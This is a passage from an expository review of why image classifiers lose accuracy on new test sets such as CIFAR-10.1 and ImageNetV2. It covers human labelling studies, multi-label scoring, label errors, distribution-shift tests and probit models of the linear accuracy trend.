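| Human D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Human E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |

FixRes and Human D have almost the same score on the old images, but FixRes lost 5.9 points on the new ones while Human D lost 0.9. Starting closer to 100% therefore doesn't fully explain why people lose less.

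People and networks also fail on different images. All five labellers got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models failed on 27 images, of which 19 showed objects, such as a cup and a nail. Only two images were in both groups. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the labellers scored between 97% and 99% on the old images and between 97% and 100% on the new ones, while FixRes's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 89.1%.

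Five labellers can support only a limited conclusion. At about 95% accuracy, the difference between two scores on 1,000 images each has a standard deviation of about one point. The labellers' average drop was 0.5 points, but since they all saw the same images, the true drop could be as high as about 2.5 points. That is still about half the smallest model drop in the table.

The labellers were also far from typical. All five were authors of the study, and four of its six authors had created ImageNetV2, so at least three labellers had helped build it. Familiarity might have helped them on the new images. However, Humans D and E had never seen the test images, and their accuracy fell by 0.9 and 0.7 points on the new images.

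The experiment therefore shows that a trained person with enough time can classify both sets almost equally well. It doesn't show whether an untrained person could do so at a glance, and crowd workers selected the new images slightly less often. The labelling times are also weak evidence that the new images are harder. The median time was a minute or less for 756 of the old images but only 714 of the new ones, a difference barely larger than chance would produce. Even on the images that people labelled this quickly, the three models in the table lost between 3.6 and 7.2 points.

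### Why one label is often too few

Each ImageNet picture is labelled with the search term that found it, even if it also shows other things. A photograph of a desk may also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, which are all ImageNet classes, but ordinary scoring accepts only one label. Shankar and colleagues give an example in which a groom and a gown fill the foreground but the official label is "picket fence". This can happen even when an image has a very high selection frequency, because the workers judged only whether the named object was present.

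*From ImageNet to Image Classification* found that models' top-1 accuracy was more than 10 points lower on images with several objects, and that this gap almost disappeared when the label of any object in the image counted as correct. Top-5 scoring also helps, but it is too lenient on other images. For example, ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a model that can't tell them apart can list all five and be marked correct.

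Some classes overlap even when an image shows only one object. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook". Other labels are wrong, often because the workers considered one class at a time. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, show a feather boa labelled "quill", which may look plausible until someone suggests "feather boa".

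The team relabelled the old validation set to fix these problems. Six models proposed labels for every image. If all six agreed with the original label, the team kept it without further checks, which left 24,889 of the 50,000 images for people to review. Five crowd workers judged each proposed label for these images, and a statistical model combined their votes, accounting for how often each worker made mistakes. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the other 3,163 images because none of their labels survived. ReaL ("reassessed labels") accuracy is the percentage of the remaining images for which a model's first answer is one of the accepted labels.

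The 50-layer ResNet's accuracy rose from 76.1% under the original labels to 82.9% under the new ReaL labels. Scored against the ReaL labels, the original labels were 90.0% accurate, slightly below the two best models, which reached 90.5%. Gains on the original labels also carried over less well among recent models. In the weaker half of the models, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with an extra 0.86 points on the ReaL labels, compared with 0.51 in the stronger half.

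Beyer and colleagues attribute part of this weakening to models learning patterns in how the original labels were chosen. Pictures in the class "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Someone who recognised everything and picked one valid name at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. The two strong models that the researchers examined on this class matched it 71% of the time. These models must have learned which of several correct names the original labels usually used, which helps on new images only if their labels follow the same pattern. Beyer and colleagues did not test whether ImageNetV2's labels do.

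### Does accepting every valid label remove the drop?

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* that the accuracy drop comes largely from accepting only one label per image. They tested 315 networks, which lost roughly 6 to 14 points of top-1 accuracy on ImageNetV2. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and less than one point for 78 networks.

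They took the labels for the old images from Beyer and colleagues, and those for ImageNetV2 from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, which followed a more thorough procedure. A strong network called EVA-02 proposed 20 labels per image, and two people chose among them. A more experienced annotator then revised their choices for the 6,425 of 10,000 images where the two disagreed or left out the original label. About 48% of ImageNetV2's images have more than one label, compared with 16% of the old ones.

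Most of that difference probably comes from the procedures. Beyer and colleagues did not look for second objects in the half of the old images on which their six models agreed with the original label. Other projects have found several labels on 11% to 33% of the old images, depending on how thoroughly they looked. Accepting more labels per image on the new set also makes it easier for models to be right there, which narrows the accuracy gap regardless of how good the models are. This bias is smaller than one would expect from the 16% and 48%, because most models give the original label anyway on the images that Beyer and colleagues skipped.

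Shankar and colleagues applied the same rules to both sets. In samples of 1,000 images from each, 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones had several valid labels.

| Study | Who labelled the two sets | Old images with several labels | New images with several labels | Drop when any valid label counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | The same people | 30.0% | 34.4% | 5 to 8 points |
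| Anzaku and colleagues | Two separate projects | 16% | 48% | 0 to 11 points |

A rough calculation shows how much a larger share of such images could matter:

expected drop = increase in their share × accuracy lost on each such image.

If models score 10 percentage points lower on images with several labels, a 4.4-point increase in the share of such images lowers top-1 accuracy by about 0.4 points, and a 32-point increase lowers it by 3.2. If they score 20 points lower, the losses are 0.9 and 6.4 points. The average network lost 11.7 points, so even the 6.4-point estimate, which relies on mismatched labels, leaves almost half of the drop unexplained.

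Fairer scoring may still shrink the drop by more than this, since it also removes the effect of overlapping classes and wrong labels. Based on the line Recht and colleagues fitted, the 50-layer ResNet should lose about 11.8 points under ordinary scoring and FixRes about 10.7. Under the fairer scoring in the labeller study, they lost 8.4 and 5.9. The study used only 1,000 images from each set, so these drops are uncertain by several points. Anzaku and colleagues also point out that it is unclear which version of ImageNetV2 the study sampled. An even mix of all three versions would produce an average drop of only about 4 points under ordinary scoring, so the sample probably came mainly from MatchedFrequency, the hardest version.

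Anzaku and colleagues also propose a stricter measure. If an image has three valid labels, for example, they compare the model's top three answers with those labels. They average the results within each group of images that have the same number of labels, then average across the groups with equal weight. On this measure, the gap between the sets falls to between 0 and 6 points.

This measure is hard to interpret. Images with one label make up 84% of the old set but count as only one group among several, so the score mostly reflects images with more than one label. The printed formula treats each of the 1,000 classes as a separate yes-or-no decision, which would put even a very poor model above 98%. The published scores on an artificial test set are around 70%, so the actual calculation must have been different.

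Anzaku and colleagues conclude that networks do as well on ImageNetV2 as on the old images, or better. That goes beyond their results, since they report that a difference remains after accounting for the number of labels. The two studies agree that ordinary scoring exaggerates the drop, but disagree on whether much of it remains after correcting for this. The study with matching labels found that a substantial part does. That part can't be compared directly with the 3.6 points left after correcting for selection frequency, because crowded pictures may also get fewer votes, so the two corrections may partly overlap.

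### Scoring well by repeating mistakes

The newest relabelling suggests that the old validation set has more outright errors than earlier work found. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used seven trained annotators, helped by models, to check all 50,000 images. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including the 3.8% on images that show no ImageNet class. An earlier partial version covering 625 classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), put the share of images with no ImageNet class at about 5%. None of the annotators was a wildlife expert, so some of their corrections to animal labels may also be wrong.

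Such errors can raise a model's score if the training labels contain the same ones. RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for sorting scanned documents into 16 types, is an extreme case. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 documents and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong, but the best published model agrees with 98.8% of the test labels. If the test set has the same error rate, at least 9% of the model's answers must be wrong but scored as correct. The errors are concentrated in certain document types, affecting 31.3% of letters but only 1.5% of résumés, so a model can learn them. About 35% of the test documents also have a near-duplicate in the training set.

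Volkov and colleagues' figures show a milder version on ImageNet. Their annotators rejected the original label of 4,150 images that do show some other ImageNet class. EVA-02 matched the original labels on about 43,940 (91.3%) of the 48,114 images that show any ImageNet class. On the images whose original label was valid, it gave a valid answer about 42,570 times, so it matched the original label there at most that many times. It must have given the rejected label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 images, or about a third. Some of these may be confusions between similar species, which would be hard for both the original labellers and the network to tell apart.

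Correcting the labels left EVA-02's score almost unchanged, because it gained about as many points as it lost. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that takes text and images, gained 5.1 points. Wrong labels on the old images therefore do little to inflate a strong ImageNet model's score, and cleaner labels on the new images would not by themselves cause an 11-point drop.

The remaining possibility is that ImageNetV2 has worse labels than the old set. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of its 10,000 labels are wrong. They took the images on which GPT-5.4 and another model, SigLIP2, gave the same answer. On the old images, that answer conflicted with the corrected labels 4.7% of the time. On ImageNetV2, it conflicted with the existing labels 11.2% of the time. Volkov and colleagues attribute the excess to labelling errors.

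This assumes that two models in agreement are as reliable on the new images as on the old. If the new images are harder for models, some of the 436 conflicts will be the models' mistakes. Others will be valid second labels, because the corrected old labels allow several answers per image and ImageNetV2's allow only one. Even if all 436 were labelling errors, they would make up 4.4% of ImageNetV2, well below the 12% of labels that are wrong in the old set, although the 4.4% is a minimum and the 12% is a full count. When ImageNetV2 was relabelled, 1.3% of its images had no valid class, compared with 3.8% of the old images in Volkov and colleagues' count. The two projects used different rules, but neither comparison suggests that the new labels are worse.

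## Can anyone detect or describe how the new images differ?

People classify the old and new images almost equally well, and the new labels seem no worse than the old ones. Networks still lose accuracy on the new images, so the two sets must differ in some way that affects networks more than people. One can look for the difference by training a network to predict which set an image comes from, as Torralba and Efros did with twelve image collections.

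### Training a network to tell old from new

Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-10.1 images, using 1,600 from each test set for training and another 400 from each for testing. Guessing would get 50% right. ResNets with 32 and 110 layers that started from random weights scored 50.1% and 50.3%. Two that had already been trained to classify CIFAR-10 scored 52.9% and 53.1%. The 95% interval for the highest score is 49.6% to 56.6%, so even that score could be due to chance.

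Even a large drop in accuracy guarantees only a small advantage for a discriminator, so this is weak evidence that the two sets are nearly identical. For example, a crude rule could call a picture new if the 110-layer ResNet misclassifies it, and old otherwise. This rule is correct for 14.8% of the new pictures and 93.5% of the old ones, or 54.2% overall. In general, if a model loses d percentage points of accuracy on the new set, the rule is right (50 + d/2)% of the time.

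A test on 800 pictures can easily miss an advantage that small. The rule would get about 433 right on average, and it takes 429 to exclude guessing at the usual 95% level, so the rule would fail the test about three times in ten. The rule also relies on the correct class labels, which the discriminators did not have. Their failure rules out a glaring difference, such as a colour cast on most of the new pictures, but not a subtler one that is still large enough to cause the drop.

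### Comparing whole samples

A two-sample test checks whether two whole collections of images could have come from the same distribution, whereas a discriminator judges images one at a time. The researcher chooses a measure of how far apart the collections are and calculates it for the original two. They then pool all the images, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the measure, many times over. If the original value exceeds 95% of the recalculated ones, a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

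Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, use a number called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It depends on a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two pictures are. For random old pictures X and X′ and random new pictures Y and Y′,

MMD² = average of k(X, X′) + average of k(Y, Y′) − 2 × average of k(X, Y).

If both sets come from the same distribution, pictures are as similar across the sets as within them, so MMD² is zero apart from chance. A simple kernel compares all pictures in the same way and can miss differences that affect only some kinds of picture. Liu and colleagues therefore train a network to extract the features that the kernel compares. They train it on half the data to maximize the ratio of MMD² to its standard deviation, then run the test on the other half.

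Liu and colleagues also show that checking a discriminator's accuracy is a special case of this test, in which the kernel records only whether the discriminator labels each picture "old" or "new". The MMD then equals the distance between the accuracy and 50%. Because this kernel ignores the discriminator's confidence, the test is much noisier.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a discriminator gives each picture a score, positive for new and negative for old. For 95% of the pictures, the scores are random values of about 0.1 in either direction. The other 5% have clear signs of their origin and are correctly scored +1 or −1. With 400 pictures from each set, the discriminator classifies about 420 of 800 correctly, which is only 1.4 standard deviations better than guessing. But the average score is +0.05 for the new pictures and −0.05 for the old ones, and that gap of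 0.1 is almost six standard deviations from zero.

A discriminator also has to learn its whole decision rule from the training half, whereas the learned kernel uses that half only to select which features to compare. The test half then determines how the two sets differ in those features.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) measured how much the choice of test matters. They altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing part of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change. Their best method used an ordinary classifier trained on the ten classes. They ran it on the original and altered samples and compared the distributions of its ten class probabilities, one class at a time, with a stricter threshold to allow for the ten comparisons. The table gives the percentage of shifts that each method detected.

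| Altered images available | Discriminator | Comparison of class probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 19 |
| 100 | 21 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 79 |

Small shifts were hard for every method to detect. The best method detected 40% of them with 1,000 images and 54% with 10,000. The tests did not include CIFAR-10.1, which has about 2,000 images, but these figures make the discriminator's failure on it unsurprising. However, the sample-level test in *AutoSciDACT* found a clear shift between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1.

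The drop in accuracy is itself evidence that the new images differ from the originals, since sampling error and tuning explain little of it. Recht and colleagues accepted in 2018 that their results ruled out identical distributions for the two sets.

However, a detectable difference does not always lower accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues also compared the official training and test digits of MNIST, which should be alike, and found a clear difference. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and better centred. The difference had no noticeable effect on accuracy. It fits Yadav and Bottou's finding that the official test digits were not a random sample.

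### Harder, or of a different kind?

The new test sets might contain the same kinds of picture as the old ones, but with a larger share of the hard kinds. Or they might contain kinds that are rare or missing in the old data. In the second case, training a network on some of the new pictures should improve its accuracy on the rest, because its training data would then include more examples of those kinds.

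Recht and colleagues ran this retraining test on CIFAR-10.1. They added 1,010 of its pictures to the 50,000 training pictures, retrained a VGG network and tested it on the other 1,011. Two runs with different random splits gave accuracies of 85.1% and 85.4%, compared with 84.9% without the extra pictures. The network therefore classified only two to five more pictures correctly, a gain well within sampling error. The researchers concluded that either the shift is not large or the network cannot learn the new distribution.

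The test is weaker than it looks because a new kind of picture could be rare and still cause the whole drop. The VGG network lost 8.3 points. If it failed on every picture of the new kind and did as well as before on the rest, that kind would make up about 9% of CIFAR-10.1. If it failed on half of them, the share would be about 19%. The retrained network would then have trained on only about 90 to 190 pictures of the new kind, spread over ten classes and mixed with more than 50,000 others. A larger set of new training pictures would give a much fairer test.

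Recht and colleagues also sketched what "harder" could mean. Suppose a model has an error rate of e on easy pictures and κe on hard ones, and the share of hard pictures rises from p to q. Its overall error rate then rises from

e(1 − p + κp) to e(1 − q + κq).

If models are ten times as likely to misclassify hard pictures as easy ones, raising the share of hard pictures from 10% to 31% doubles the error rate. That factor would be the same for every model, whatever its error rate on easy pictures, but the actual factors ranged from less than 2 to about 3. Either the pictures must have more levels of difficulty than easy and hard, or which pictures are hard must vary by model. The researchers offered this calculation only as an illustration.

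A finer version of the same idea does better. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, trained several ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and averaged the probabilities p₁ to p₁₀ that they gave to the ten classes for each test picture. They then calculated the entropy,

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₀ log p₁₀),

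which is zero when all the networks are certain of the same class and about 2.3 when the probability is spread evenly over all ten. The average of this number over the course of training is the picture's confusion score. It needs no labels for the test pictures.

The four sets they scored included CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10, a noisier collection. Lu, Nott and colleagues introduced CIFAR-10.2, a second new test set for CIFAR-10, in a 2020 workshop paper called *Harder or different?* The accuracies in the table are lower than usual because the networks trained without altered copies of the pictures.

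| Test set | Mean confusion score | Accuracy after 100 passes through the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.357 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.550 | 71% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.538 | 69% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.640 | 57% |

Şimşek and colleagues then sorted the pictures into 40 groups by confusion score, measured accuracy in each group on the old test set, and reweighted the groups to match their shares in a new set. Engstrom and colleagues did the same kind of reweighting with selection frequencies. If the new set differs only in its proportions of the same kinds of picture, the reweighted accuracy should match the actual accuracy on it. The prediction worked best for CIFAR-10.1 and worst for CINIC-10. Most of the drop in accuracy came from pictures with high confusion scores, while error rates on the least confusing pictures were similar in the old and new sets.

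This favours "harder" over "different" for CIFAR-10.1, with two reservations. First, the prediction depends on when during training the entropy is measured. Very early passes gave predictions that were too low, later ones gave predictions that were too high, and the fifth pass worked best. Because the best pass was known only afterwards, the good fit is weaker evidence. Second, the score comes from networks much like the ones whose errors it predicts, so an entirely new kind of picture would probably also be scored as hard.

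Confusion alone does not explain why accuracy is slightly lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10.1, since CIFAR-10.2 also has a slightly lower average confusion score. The method misses pictures for which the networks confidently predict the same wrong class, either because the label is wrong or because something in the picture misleads them all.

Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023), in *Deephys*, looked for new kinds of picture in CIFAR-10.2 by examining individual neurons, the units inside a network that each respond to certain features. They trained a ResNet with a layer of 50 neurons just before its output. For each neuron, they measured how much its highest average response to any class fell on the new set, and whether it still responded to the same classes. By both measures, responses changed a lot when they recoloured digits whose colour had revealed the answer, but barely changed on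 CIFAR-10.2, although accuracy was about 10 points lower. Responses also changed little on ImageNetV2, unlike on sketches or pictures in a painted style.

Sarkar and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10.2 drop to mislabelled and difficult pictures. They show examples from the plane and dog classes but do not count such pictures, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from either cause. Their measures are also averages over whole classes. If a tenth of the pictures in a class failed to activate a neuron, its average response would fall by only a tenth, but accuracy could fall by several points.

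### A description in words

These methods don't identify what a person would see in the harder pictures. Recht and colleagues suggested three possible differences: object size, filters such as black-and-white or sepia, and unusual poses. With a correct description, developers could alter training pictures in the same way and perhaps recover some of the lost accuracy.

The earlier calculation for images with several labels also applies to these candidates. If models score 20 points lower on black-and-white photographs, the share of these photographs in ImageNetV2 would have to be 18 percentage points higher than in the old set to explain even the 3.6 points left after Engstrom and colleagues' correction, and almost 60 points higher to explain the full drop. The ImageNetV2 team would hardly have missed such a difference in 33 rounds of review, during which they removed heavily edited pictures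 and those with very small objects. Filters and object size are therefore unlikely to explain much of the drop on ImageNetV2 by themselves, but the review gives less reason to dismiss unusual poses.

Şimşek and colleagues found that the most confusing pictures in their four sets included greyscale pictures, unusual backgrounds or object colours, and objects without their typical features, such as planes with no visible wings or tail. The pictures that the networks got wrong with little confusion included planes over the sea classified as ships and dogs with pointed ears classified as cats. These observations give some support to the suggestions about filters and poses. But such pictures also occur in the old test set, and the researchers did not count them to see whether they are more common in CIFAR-10.1.

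Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, automated the search with a system called VisDiff. It works in three steps:

1. A model called BLIP-2 writes captions for 20 random pictures from each set.
2. The language model GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes differences between the sets. The system repeats these two steps with other random pictures.
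3. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits a picture, scores every proposal on all the pictures in both sets. The system ranks the proposals by how well they separate the sets.

The top description of how ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet was "photos taken from Instagram". The ImageNetV2 photographs came from Flickr, so this can only refer to their style. Dunlap and colleagues conjecture that the dates of the photographs explain both the style and part of the accuracy drop. The new pictures are slightly more recent, and Instagram grew from 50 million users in 2012 to 300 million in 2014.

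They also compared the sets class by class. The new pictures of dining tables more often showed people posing, those of hand-held computers showed apps like Twitter and WhatsApp, and those of horizontal bars showed men's gymnastics. The last difference is clearly real, because Recht and colleagues had noticed the same large number of pictures from the 2012 Olympics. Others may be flukes, because ImageNetV2 has only ten pictures per class and a search through a thousand classes will turn up some striking differences by chance.

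Dunlap and colleagues did not test whether Instagram-style pictures cause the drop, and other results suggest that the photographs' dates are not the main cause. Accuracy also fell on CIFAR-10.1, even though its images come from the same Tiny Images collection as CIFAR-10's. On ImageNet, the TopImages version of the new test set comes from the same years as MatchedFrequency, yet models do better on TopImages than on the original test set. Newer photographs could still contribute to the drop if the hard ones tend to be in the Instagram style.

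The effect of people in the pictures is easier to assess, because Dunlap and colleagues measured it on the old ImageNet pictures. They used an object detector to find people and included only classes with similar numbers of pictures with and without people. A 50-layer ResNet scored 67.2% on pictures with people and 70.0% on the others, and a 101-layer ResNet scored 68.8% and 72.3%. If the share of pictures with people were 20 percentage points higher in ImageNetV2, these differences would lower accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.7 points. Even if every new picture showed a person and no old one did, the drop would be less than 4 points.

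VisDiff might also have missed the right description. On 50 difficult pairs of image sets with a known difference, its first answer was right 61% of the time, and one of its first five was right 80% of the time. GPT-4 receives only the captions, so it cannot propose a difference that they leave out. A caption such as "a dog on a sofa" omits that the dog is small, half out of the frame or facing away. When the researchers showed 40 pictures at once to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, its first answer was right slightly less often, at 57%. They attributed this to detail lost in combining the pictures into one.

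## Why do models keep their ranking, and have newer models closed the gap?

Nobody has been able to describe what makes the ImageNetV2 images harder than the original ImageNet images, but a network's accuracy on the original set predicts its accuracy on the new one to within about a percentage point. A simple theory that assigns one number to each image and one to each network reproduces this relationship. The theory also gives a baseline for judging whether vision models from 2025 and 2026 do better than the old pattern predicts.

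### Difficulty and skill

The theory expresses accuracy on the probit scale. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts an accuracy to its probit value, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. A step of a given size on this scale covers many more percentage points near 50% than near 100%.

Recht and colleagues assume that every image has a difficulty τ, and that the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Every network has a skill s, and it classifies an image correctly with probability

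Φ(s − τ).

A network has a 50% chance on an image whose difficulty equals its skill, and an 84% chance on an image one unit easier.

To get the network's accuracy, we average this probability over all the images. Φ(s − τ) is the chance that a standard normal random number Z falls below s − τ, which is the same as the chance that Z + τ falls below s. The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, so Z + τ has mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Therefore

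accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives the accuracy on the probit scale, a = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1). Now take an old test set with values μ₁ and σ₁ and a new one with μ₂ and σ₂. Solving the old equation for s and putting the result into the new one gives

a_new = u × a_old + v,

where u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

The skill s no longer appears, so all networks lie on the same straight line. Since u is always positive, a network that does better on the old images also does better on the new ones, apart from random variation. If difficulty varies equally in both sets, u is 1, and every network loses the same amount on the probit scale.

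### Predicting the other networks from one

One network is enough to test the simplest version, with u = 1. The 152-layer ResNet's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, or from 0.782 to 0.440 on the probit scale, a shift of 0.342. Subtracting 0.342 from the other models' old probit scores gives these predictions, with accuracies in percent.

| Model | Old accuracy | On the probit scale | After the shift | Predicted new accuracy | Actual new accuracy |
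|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 0.950 | 0.608 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 0.164 | −0.178 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Fisher vectors, largest version | 35.1 | −0.383 | −0.725 | 23.4 | 24.1 |

The predictions are good even for Fisher vectors, which are not neural networks. The smallest Fisher vector model had an old accuracy of about 21%, which gives a prediction of about 13%. Its actual new accuracy was 15.0%, and the straight line in ordinary percentages missed that by much more. The predictions are still slightly too low for weak models and slightly too high for the best one. A slope u of about 0.95 would remove most of this pattern. Under the theory, this slope would mean that the new images vary a little more in difficulty as well as being harder on average.

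The same shift lowers accuracy by a different number of percentage points depending on where a model starts. A shift of 0.342 lowers an old accuracy of 57% by 13.6 points, 90% by 7.4 points and 99% by only 1.4. This explains why the best model on CIFAR-10.1 lost 2.9 points while the weakest lost 15.4. The 110-layer ResNet's shift there was 0.47. Applying that shift to the other two models predicts 95.3% for the best and 69.0% for the weakest, close to their actual scores of 95.5% and 67.9%. The best model therefore lost fewer points because it started at a higher accuracy, not because it handled the harder pictures much better. By the same reasoning, a uniform increase in difficulty would produce about the same steep slope that counted as evidence against adaptive overfitting.

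The good fit does not show that image difficulty is normally distributed. Recht and colleagues warn against treating the theory as the true explanation, and point out that other S-shaped curves would give a similar line. Accuracies alone cannot show whether difficulty varies within a set. If every old image had one difficulty and every new image had another, slightly higher one, σ would be zero in both sets and the predictions in the table would be identical. The mixture of easy and hard images that Recht and colleagues sketched in 2018 also produces a line when accuracies are plotted as ordinary percentages.

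Şimşek and colleagues' confusion scores are some independent evidence that images vary in difficulty and that CIFAR-10.1 has more hard ones. But a single difficulty score per image cannot be right for both people and networks, because the trained human labellers and the networks mislabelled mostly different images.

### Networks that fail on the same images

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) explains the linear trend without assuming a particular distribution of difficulty. It starts from the finding that ImageNet models tend to get the same images right and wrong.

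Suppose that networks A, B and C get 60%, 70% and 80% of the old images right, and that each one gets every image right that a weaker one does. The images then fall into layers: 60% that all three networks get right, 10% that only B and C get right, and 10% that only C gets right. B's lead over A is the size of the second layer, and C's lead over B is the size of the third. If these two layers grow or shrink by about the same factor on a new test set, B stays close to the straight line between A and C in a plot of new accuracy against old accuracy.

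Real networks are close to being layered like this. For every pair among 66 ImageNet models, Mania and Sra measured how often the weaker model was right on an image that the stronger one got wrong. This never happened on more than 9% of images, and for 76% of the pairs it happened on less than 5%. If models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made unrelated mistakes, it would happen on 14%.

The layers also have to change by similar amounts. For every group of three models, Mania and Sra compared how common each pattern of right and wrong answers was on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, leaving out images that all three got right or all three got wrong. The share of images with a given pattern shrank by at most 31% or grew by at most 38%, give or take less than a percentage point. If three perfectly layered models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, changes of that size can move the middle model at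 most 5.5 points away from the line through the other two.

This result requires both that the models make similar mistakes and that the images change only modestly. If the three models made unrelated mistakes, changes within the same limits could give them new accuracies of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which would put the middle model last. With a large enough change in the images, even perfectly layered models could go from 60%, 70% and 80% to 50%, 90% and 90%.

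This explains the stable ranking better than it explains how closely the models follow the line. Real models are only approximately layered, and for them the limit rises from 5.5 to about 8.4 points, yet no model in the study is more than about one point from the probit curve. Mania and Sra also found that two joined line segments in ordinary percentages explain 99.7% of the variation in the new scores, compared with 99.8% for the probit curve and 98.8% for a single straight line. They did not establish whether the models are so similar because of their shared training data or because of the kinds of network people build.

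### Where the line holds and where it breaks

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test of the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*, training more than 3,000 models. On the probit scale, a straight line explained 99.5% of the variation in CIFAR-10.1 scores across 1,060 models, and 99.6% of the variation in ImageNetV2 scores across 219. These percentages are so high partly because the models range from very poor to very good, but the fits also look close when plotted.

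The models included nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and several kinds of neural network. Using CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues also varied the settings, stopped training after each pass through the data, and trained on as little as 1% of the training images. All of these changes only moved models along the line. A half-trained network therefore has about the same accuracy on the new test set as a fully trained but simpler network that matches it on the old one.

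Similar lines appeared for some larger changes in the data. One task was to identify buildings and land use in satellite images from later years than the training images, and the line explained 98.4% of the variation across 162 models. But some changes break the pattern:

- In a task to detect tumours in tissue samples, the new samples came from a hospital that was absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread.
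- When Miller and colleagues added random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test pictures independently, the line explained only 44% of the variation. With noise whose pixels varied together in the same way as those of real CIFAR-10 pictures, it explained 93%.
- ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a 50-layer ResNet got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than this ResNet score near chance on it, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. The plot therefore has a sharp bend where a line would be.

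ImageNet-A also shows why it mattered that no models were run on the pictures in CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 until the sets were final. Choosing pictures that one model got wrong would have lowered that model's accuracy more than other models', distorting the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and new test sets.

Miller and colleagues offer a geometric account of when to expect a line. Imagine two classes as round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, and a classifier that separates them with a flat boundary. The new data rescale the distance between the centres by a factor α and the width of the clouds, σ, by a factor γ. They also move the centres by a distance β in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so the move hardly affects classifiers chosen without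 knowledge of it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|a_new − (α/γ) × a_old| ≤ (β/(γσ)) × √(2 log(2/δ) / d),

and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as d grows. The argument fails if someone picks the direction to hurt particular classifiers, or if extra training data contain information about it. It also fails if the noise changes the shape of the clouds, which is what led Miller and colleagues to try the matched noise.

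The formula does not describe ImageNetV2 directly. Its line must pass through zero on the probit scale, which means a classifier with 50% accuracy on the old data also gets 50% on the new data, but AlexNet fell from 56.5% on ImageNet to 44.0% on ImageNetV2. The formula covers two classes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, whereas ImageNet has a thousand. However, the formula's exception for extra training data fits the later results.

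### Attempts to get above the line

Since a better network is expected to score higher on the new images anyway, a higher score there does not show that a training method makes networks more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness, the accuracy a model has on the new data beyond what its old accuracy predicts:

effective robustness = new accuracy − β(old accuracy).

Here the function β is the line fitted to ordinary models, on a scale very similar to the probit scale. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. Taori and colleagues also defined relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new test set when a method is applied to an existing model. Both measures matter because a method could lift a model above the line merely by lowering its accuracy on the old test set, without improving its accuracy on the new one.

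One study of 204 ImageNet models included 86 that used methods meant to improve robustness, such as training on distorted or adversarial pictures. These methods barely improved robustness on ImageNetV2. A model's robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur and noise correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

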